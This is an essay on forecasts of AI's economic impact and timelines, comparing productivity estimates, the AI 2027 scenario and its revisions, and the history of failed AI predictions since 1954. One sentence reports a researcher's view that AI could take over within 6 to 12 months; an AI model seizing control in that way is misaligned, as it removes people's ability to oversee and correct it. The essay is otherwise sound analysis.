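Suppose an employee costs a firm $20 per customer complaint, and a machine can handle one for $19. The firm has a reason to replace the employee, but saves only $1 per complaint. If the machine costs $4 per complaint, the employee loses the same work, but the firm saves $16, which it can use to cut prices, expand or hire people for other jobs. The $19 machine is so-so automation, meaning it is good enough to replace the employee but not to raise productivity much. Heavy job losses therefore would not prove that AI was making an economy much richer.

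In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, a Fortune interview (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu added that the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out the savings. He would prefer AI that lets people do things they could not do before. His example of such an expansion is podcasts, which greatly increased the demand for news.

However, a machine doesn't have to stay so-so. If its cost per complaint falls from $19 to $4, the firm gets the larger saving without replacing any more workers. How long the problem lasts depends on how fast AI gets cheaper and better at tasks firms have already automated.

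### Acemoglu's estimate step by step

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital cannot explain. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving in that share. If tasks that make up 10% of the economy become 5% cheaper, the gain is about 0.5%.

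MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs:

1. Tasks that AI could affect make up about 20% of the economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by about 27%.
4. Labour accounts for about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks. Multiplying 27% by 53.5% gives an overall saving of about 14%.

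The result is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over ten years. An economy that would have produced $100 billion would produce $100.66 billion with the same labour and capital.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high, because the studies behind it looked at easy-to-learn tasks, where the worker or the model can tell whether the result is good. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the circumstances, and there may be no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks, he predicts a gain of less than 0.53%.

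The formula counts savings on work that people already do. It largely leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery, which could matter more than those savings. It also assumes that AI's savings per task over the next ten years will be similar to those in the early studies.

His forecast had barely changed by June 2026, when he told Lichtenberg that he expected about 0.55% over the next decade. He expected firms to profitably automate about 5% of tasks in the near term, which would add 1% to 1.5% to GDP. He said that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. His estimate depends heavily on that judgement, so anyone who expects AGI within ten years has little reason to accept it.

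In July he published the essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) ran in translation. He points out that the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997, yet consumers gained little from it over the next twenty years. He blames company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. Unreliability may have contributed too, since at 95% accuracy a 300-word letter would contain about 15 wrong words.

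By October he said there was "no doubt" about the impressive capabilities of current models, but that laboratories might be producing "distorted intelligence" that breaks down as people demand more of it. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) answered in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that a system could be both superintelligent and distorted. If Gans is right, signs of distortion are poor evidence that economic gains will stay small.

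### How different inputs change the answer

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The formula multiplies several estimates together, and three of theirs were higher. They thought AI could affect three times as much of the economy, that firms would use it for about twice the share of the tasks it could affect, and that it would save about one and a half times as much on each task.

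In December 2025, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, by the Yale economist Merali (2025), reported much larger gains. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 language models, on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. People with AI earned 81.3% more base pay per minute, mainly because they finished faster. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%.

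Merali then projected this trend to the fifth year of the decade, when tasks would take 0.92⁵, or about 66%, of the time they take with the models he tested. A worker with AI would then be 1.813 ÷ 0.66, or about 2.75, times as fast as one without it, a gain of 175%. He put this gain into Acemoglu's formula and got about 20%.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Merali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 19.9% |
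| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | All |
| Effect on each task | 27% saving | 40% saving | 175% speed-up |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 19.9% |

Merali's figure is about 30 times Acemoglu's, almost entirely because of two changes. He removed the 23% factor, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages, and replaced a 27% saving with a 175% speed-up.

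The second change is more doubtful, because a firm cannot save more than 100% of what a task costs. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 64% less time, and putting 64% into the formula gives a gain of about 7%, not 20%. The formula is only an approximation when changes are this large. If people bought proportionately more of these services as they became cheaper, the gain would be about 12%.

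Removing the 23% is also questionable. A model may be cheap to run, but firms still have to check its work, connect it to their systems and reorganise around it, costs that Narayanan and Kapoor stress. With a 64% saving, the estimate is about 1.7% using Acemoglu's 23% and about 3.6% using Aghion and Bunel's 50%.

The 8% trend is uncertain too. It comes from about three years of models, is barely statistically significant, and has to hold for years. Merali found no clear gain on multi-step tasks that used outside tools. But he gave people ordinary chatbots with very limited access to tools, so his results probably understate what current agents can do. His formula also leaves out any gain from faster research, so he thinks 20% may be too low.

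Another of his findings could support either side. On written and analytical tasks, the best models working alone averaged above 6 out of 7. People using the models averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models made the work worse. Much of the improvement in AI may go to waste if firms keep people in charge of such tasks, which would fit the slow view, but quality could rise quickly if firms let the models work alone.

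*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, gives three scenarios in which AI raises productivity by 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% by 2030. The lowest figure is close to Acemoglu's, though over six years instead of ten. Carollo and colleagues judged AI's effect on productivity so far to be small.

### Hanson's case for simple statistics

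In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the view that machine learning has modest effects. He repeated a computer scientist's remark that most firms wanting advanced machine learning really "just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression fits a simple formula to past data, such as one that estimates a flat's price from its floor area. If half the records give the area in square feet and half in square metres, converting them all to one unit will usually help far more than replacing the formula with a deep network.

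Hanson compared deep learning to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes. Such an invention makes for impressive demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. Deep learning needed a lot of data and skilled staff, so he expected it to succeed in a few big applications, perhaps including self-driving cars. Elsewhere, he thought, firms that adopted it because it was fashionable would often do worse than with older methods. He relied on what people in the industry had told him and gave no measurements.

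His advice probably still holds for a firm that wants to predict next month's sales from its own records. But as a forecast about deep learning, it did not account for large language models. A small firm can use one of these ready-trained models to draft a contract or write a program without any data or specialists of its own.

Hanson also said that in a real transformation the industry would grow enormously, many kinds of business would gain new revenue, and share prices would rise far more than they had by 2016. AI developers have since met much of the first test. Carollo and colleagues report that the firms producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output. Success across the wider economy is much less clear, since most firms still use AI little or not at all.

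Hanson expected a bust "soon", but none came soon, and a crash in AI shares ten years later would not make that forecast right. He also said deep learning could not remake the world economy in two decades, a prediction that covers the years to 2036.

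## The view that it has outrun expectations and will soon transform the economy

While Hanson thought deep learning could not remake the world economy by 2036, some forecasters now expect it to do so well before then. They think AI has already advanced faster than most people predicted. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate prediction, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

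Past surprises don't show what will happen next, so these forecasters base their predictions on how models improve. They argue that companies keep adding computing power and data, which lowers models' prediction error by a predictable amount. Models with lower error can do more, and more capable models speed up research on their successors.

Forecasters were using computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive long before language models existed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and reached a median date of 2050. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the current acceleration compounds, "the naive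 extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Computing power has grown fairly steadily, yet forecasters have used it to support dates decades apart, so the dates must depend heavily on the other steps in their forecasts.

### From computing power to prediction error

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

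*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 ÷ *D*⁰·²⁸

*N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The loss, *L*, measures the model's error in predicting the next token. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is partly unpredictable.

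Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81. The part of the loss that training can remove falls by half, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in computation.

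Believers in rapid progress stress how regular this relationship is, while sceptics can point out how quickly the cost rises. The 2022 formula covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning.

### From prediction error to abilities

When a model's loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81, the typical probability it gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. That rise doesn't show whether the model has learned to write a working program.

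But loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard sum, and a larger model raises the probability given to those answers from 1% to 99%. The larger model has learned to do the sums, but this lowers the average loss by less than 0.0005. Slightly better guesses about punctuation and common phrases could lower it much more.

Small improvements can also cause sudden jumps in success on long tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi, where errors build up. Raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. Even a forecaster who knew the future loss exactly would still have to guess when such jumps would come.

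The AI Futures Project, which made the *AI 2027* forecast, accepts much of this. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) says that most of the group's uncertainty about dates comes from not knowing what abilities a given amount of computing power will produce. The group now gives more weight to direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. This avoids having to infer ability from loss, but its forecast dates then depend on short recent trends in ability, which are less regular than the scaling law.

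### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave the most specific account of how this might happen. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The team expected the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Their story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models increasingly speed up the company's own research.

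| Date in the scenario | Main events | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents go on sale but are unreliable, and few people use them | |
| Early 2026 | Agents write code well under close management | 1.5 times |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise its AI research | |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work | About 2 times |
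| January 2027 | A new model nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | AI becomes a superhuman programmer | 4 times |
| September 2027 | AI is better at AI research than any person | 50 times |

In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need scarce chips and each extra programmer adds less than the one before. Overall progress speeds up even less. If algorithms and computing power each normally account for half of it, the new rate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5, or 2.5 times the usual rate, which the scenario describes as roughly double.

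OpenBrain then uses its automated programmers to build training exercises for skills its models lack, including choosing which experiments to run. By September it makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The scenario has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they keep racing.

Most of the economy adopts the technology late. OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of its superhuman programmer only in July 2027, after which companies almost stop hiring programmers. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to this sequence, because the first customer for automated research is the company that built it. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks wouldn't delay the early stages, though it could still delay the economic effects.

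### How the scenario compares with events

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the measurable predictions in its scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the project had predicted for a leading company. The project had also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted.

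The 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%. To its credit, the group chose a method that made its scenario look worse.

The most important prediction, how much AI would speed up AI research, drives the rest of the scenario and was among those furthest behind schedule. After publication, the group decided that it had overestimated this speedup in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had first assumed for the start of the scenario. The revenue and computing predictions could therefore be nearly right even though the speedup was well behind.

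In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It thought the scenario was wrong about China nationalising AI research but about right in predicting that Chinese models would be six months behind.

Outsiders have disagreed about how well the scenario is doing. *Checking in on AI-2027* found the mid-2025 predictions only about a month late, but noted that they were the easiest to check. A year on, FutureSearch wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality, though its forecasters had expected superhuman programmers later than the scenario did. Naam (2026) was much more critical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finding that the tasks AI completes in the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those it completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google. So far, the scenario has predicted the AI business better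 than it has predicted how well agents handle messy work.

### How the authors' dates have moved

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. 2027 could be the most likely single year even if AGI would probably arrive after it. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

Their dates moved later during 2025. By early 2026 Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s. The dates then moved earlier again. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 for an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a similar swing among other experts,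 who doubted short timelines in 2025 but in early 2026 began predicting rapid change.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a simple way to estimate when this will happen. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2 times, a doubling every five months, and a speed-up of 20 times for an automated coder. The result therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

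The forecast is very sensitive to the present speed-up it assumes. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 4 times in an April survey, which would bring the automated coder forward to September 2027. METR's study of programmers suggested between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.1 would delay the automated coder until late 2029. Uncertainty about the present speed-up therefore shifts the forecast by about two years, and whether the trend will last is a separate uncertainty.

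In November the group moved its dates again, in response to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They now think AI will probably become better at AI research than the best human teams in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

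In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%. The group deserves credit for admitting the error and changing its forecast, but a model that was this far off within three months is a weak basis for confident dates, including the new ones.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now sees a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

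### Transformation over decades

Some people expect AI to transform the economy but think it will take much longer. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years, or around 2045, until AI can do all remote work, meaning any job a person could do from a computer at home. He considered this timeline short by most people's standards, and noted that the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than 100 years. Erdil expects far more automation than Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people will keep directing and checking AI's work.

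Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo's camp mainly about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI would keep improving itself at an accelerating rate even with no additional chips. Erdil thinks this is unlikely, and he sees no existing trend that would lead to the automation of everything within two or three years.

Erdil's other reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking through a crowded room, are often harder for machines than chess or algebra. He expects this to hold back agents too. An agent might write an excellent contract but fail to notice that the client has changed their mind.

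Believers in shorter timelines reply that Erdil pays too little attention to AI that thinks much faster and better than any person. If the cleverest person alive were only as clever as today's average person, and everyone's brain ran 50 times slower, technology would surely advance more slowly. Much faster and cleverer minds should therefore speed it up. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't show how long building factories or waiting for experiments would still take.

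More evidence may not settle the disagreement soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Differing definitions of AGI explain only part of this.

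### From AI research to all other work

The weakest step in the argument for short timelines is the one from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do nearly everything else. Marcus's point about checking applies here, because an AI researcher can often run some code and look at a score, whereas someone negotiating a merger may wait a year to find out whether a decision was good, and may leave few records a model could learn from.

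Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report on Anthropic concerns how fast AI is automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will be automated but expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back afterwards, so the report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has no firm view on it.

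*AI 2027* suggests two ways around the shortage. OpenBrain pays people about $4 billion a year to record themselves doing long tasks. Its automated researchers also look for more efficient learning methods, and by September 2027 its models need only about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn a skill, far less than earlier models needed. If AI could learn a job from a few months' experience, as a new employee does, the lack of records would matter much less. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on a discovery that automated researchers have not yet made.

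Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, offers some evidence against a different bottleneck, the computing power needed for experiments. Extra work by AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into this limit, which he thinks rules out some economists' strongest claims about the bottleneck. He still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", since the limit could take effect later. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* says progress could also be delayed because some research can't be done in parallel. A million automated researchers would still have to wait for one experiment to finish if its result determined what to try next.

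None of this answers the objection about data. If that objection is right, AI companies could automate their own research within a few years while most other office work changed much more slowly, on a timetable closer to Erdil's.

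## Whether the broken promises of 1954 to 1990 count against today's

For about 70 years, people have promised that machines would soon match human intelligence, and the early dates all passed without one that did. Sceptics often cite this record as a reason to distrust current forecasts. The strength of their argument depends on what the early researchers promised and on how much evidence a long run of failures provides about the next thirty years.

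### The early promises

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. According to IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954), it translated more than sixty sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. Linguists had attached numbered codes to words in its dictionary. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, the reverse of the English order, so *gyeneral* had code 21 and *mayor* had code 110. When the computer reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

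Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He thought scientific and technical writing might need up to a hundred rules. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that IBM would design a computer for translation, which should be ready in three to five years.

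In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns from examples. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt predicted that it "may eventually be able to learn, make decisions, and translate languages". He gave no date, and much larger networks now do all three.

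Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, gave dates for their predictions. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints four predictions from a talk that Simon gave in 1957. Within ten years, a computer would be world chess champion, another would discover and prove an important new theorem, a third would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

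In work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources, and he quotes several bolder ones. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off explosive progress in science by 1978. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation.

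| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important areas of several languages | 1957 to 1959 | Free translation between many languages spread after 2006, about 50 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Clearly true by 2026, up to 59 years late |
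| Simon and Newell: critics value a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Simon and Newell: most theories in psychology are programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Has not happened |
| Good, 1962: machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Did not happen by then, and in 1970 Good moved his date to about 1994 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI is substantially solved | About 1997 | Did not happen by then |

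In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions of 1957 "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He has a point about their content, since at least two of the four have come true. But he had said they would come true within ten years, and anyone who planned on that date would have waited another thirty for the chess champion alone.

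### The reports that cut off funding

American agencies funded machine translation research for about a decade before asking a committee to review it. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, was already known as a doubter. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

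The ALPAC report (1966) found that no program could produce a useful translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". One program's translation of a space biology article referred to the "radiation belts/regions/flanges of earth/land/soil", leaving the reader to choose the right words. People who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even after human editing, comprehension was 13% lower. The Air Force's machine translation service took an average of 109 days to return a document, partly because of queues and editing.

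The committee also doubted that anyone needed the technology, and a better program would not have answered that objection. The government was spending only about $13 million a year on translation, and one of its services had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month.

ALPAC noted that the 1954 demonstration's translations were easier to read than those produced ten years later. Hutchins (1996) calls this comparison unfair because the first program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones had to translate text nobody had prepared for them. But the comparison shows why the demonstration misled people. Six rules were enough for sentences that the linguists had chosen to fit them, and Dostert assumed that ordinary scientific prose would need only about a hundred.

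Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor, but faults ALPAC for considering only the American government's need for Russian documents and ignoring commerce. ALPAC's report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though it did not stop all work at once. Georgetown's project had already lost its funding in 1963. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions that still had translation projects.

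Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a broader review from the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, who spent two months on it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) found that researchers had entered the field with "high hopes that are very far from having been realised". He saw respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but less than expected. He thought work on robots, which was supposed to link the two, was even more disappointing.

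Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows far faster than the size of the problem. If a chess player has 30 possible moves at each turn, a program must consider 810,000 sequences to look four turns ahead and about 656 billion to look eight turns ahead. A method that works on a small puzzle may therefore be useless on a real one. In his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. McCarthy also wrote that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, though recognising it did not mean they had overcome it.

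The Science Research Council published the report in 1973, and the British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities. The American defence research agency also cut its spending on AI around the same time. Historians often call the following years the first AI winter, a period when disappointment led to cuts in funding and interest. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this, because membership of the AI group of the main American computing society almost tripled between 1973 and 1978. The cuts hurt some large laboratories badly, but the field as a whole kept growing.

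### The expert-systems boom

Business interest revived in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply "if this, then that" rules taken from human specialists. One of the first commercial successes, R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook Muehlhauser quotes. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, which prompted large programmes in the United States and Britain.

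In 1984 a panel of senior AI scientists introduced the term "AI winter" to warn that excessive expectations might end in disaster. Three years later the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, partly because ordinary workstations had become as good and were cheaper. Many expert systems also proved expensive to maintain because people had to write and update every rule, and a case that the rules did not cover could produce an absurd answer.

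This boom differed from the earlier one because some of its products worked and saved money. In the terms used for today's systems, they were capable within a narrow range but unreliable outside it. Disappointment came when companies tried to extend the method, as it had with translation.

### Machine translation after ALPAC

Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and later developed the translation program SYSTRAN. The US Air Force began using it for Russian in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts from English into French, which was feasible because forecasts repeat a small vocabulary in similar sentences. Dostert had promised translation only in "important functional areas", so his prediction could leniently be called about twenty years late rather than fifty.

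Those programs still followed rules that people had written. Around 1990, IBM researchers instead had a program learn from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. It estimated which words in one language corresponded to which in the other, and which sequences of words were common. In the 1954 demonstration, linguists had written a special rule to make the computer translate *nauka o* as "science of" rather than "science about". A program that learned from text could make the same choice because English writers use "science of" much more often.

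Google launched a free translation service using statistical methods in 2006 and began switching it to neural networks in 2016. CIO's *Computerized language translation started 58 years ago* reported that by 2012 a person could type the sentences from 1954 into a phone and get a translation in about ten seconds. The IBM machine had needed only six or seven seconds per sentence. The great improvement was in range, since the phone could attempt almost any sentence in dozens of languages.

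Translation research then helped produce today's chatbots. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper behind modern language models, tested its design mainly by translating English into German and French. By 2026, a language model could turn a Russian physics paper into readable English in seconds without a human editor, which meets ALPAC's definition of machine translation. Models still make mistakes, particularly in languages with little written text, and people need to check translated contracts and medical documents.

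Cheap translation also met needs that ALPAC had not considered. Few people would pay a translator to read them a menu or a message from a stranger, but many now use a phone for both. ALPAC was right in 1966 that useful machine translation was not in sight, but the failure of hand-written rules turned out to be poor evidence of what programs could do once they learned from large amounts of text.

One way to apply this history is to multiply the timelines of today's promises by the same factors. Chess took 40 years when Simon and Newell had promised ten, and general translation took more than 50 when Dostert had promised five at most. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive spoke of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 29 months later. If that takes four times as long as promised, it will arrive in mid-2035, and if it takes ten times as long, around the end of 2049.

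These factors come from only two promises, both of which eventually came true, so they leave out promises that never have. They may also be too pessimistic for today's AI companies, whose leaders' recent promises have taken one to three times as long to come true as the leaders said they would.

### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser thinks the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it. One of his examples is Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This makes his economic forecast less extreme than it sounds but hardly changes his technical forecast, because even if machines can do every job, people may still do some of them while machines are used where they are more valuable.

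Muehlhauser's case is stronger on a famous 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and later called the quotation "made up". The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel about the moon for months at a time, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

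Many experts were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research began, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two periods have now passed, but the largest group's forecast has not yet been proved wrong.

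AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median answer in that survey at 50 years, later than in most surveys since 2005, though this median is rough because the survey apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years. By contrast, all six public predictions from before 1980 in a collection that AI Impacts studied were for less than 30 years ahead. Public predictions may therefore make researchers seem more optimistic than they were, perhaps because people who expect nothing dramatic have less reason to say so publicly.

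Muehlhauser thinks the expert-systems boom was mostly about selling specialised programs. He knows of only three predictions of human-level machines published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from trends in computing power. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. The record shows a period of bold promises by a few prominent people, followed by about two decades in which experts rarely made such claims. It therefore does not support the common story that AI researchers have constantly promised human-level machines.

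### Solved problems that stop counting

The record can also look worse than it was because of the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Lighthill wrote in 1972 that machines had made good progress at reading printed characters, but he classed this as an extension of ordinary automation. In 2020 Conversable Economist called most of what people describe as AI "machine learning", which seems to treat learning from data as something less than AI.

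Sometimes the change of mind is reasonable. Many early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue then beat the world champion through fast search and knowledge of chess, though it couldn't hold a conversation. People who stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence after that had learned that a machine could play it well without being generally intelligent.

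People tend to discount an achievement in AI once a machine has managed it. This tendency, called the AI effect, is a good reason to judge each promise by its original wording, which sceptics fail to do when they dismiss translation or chess in hindsight. But it does not excuse the missed dates or show that machines can do any work a person can.

### Whether forecasters always say "twenty years"

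People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950, classing 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). They considered the expert result weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They found no support for a rival theory that forecasters choose dates near the end of their own lives.

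Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had compared experts with non-experts using a spreadsheet column that actually recorded how people had reached their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. After the correction, 27% of AI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI and 47% for futurists. Predictions still clustered in that range, but most strongly among people who had chosen to work on or write about human-level machines.

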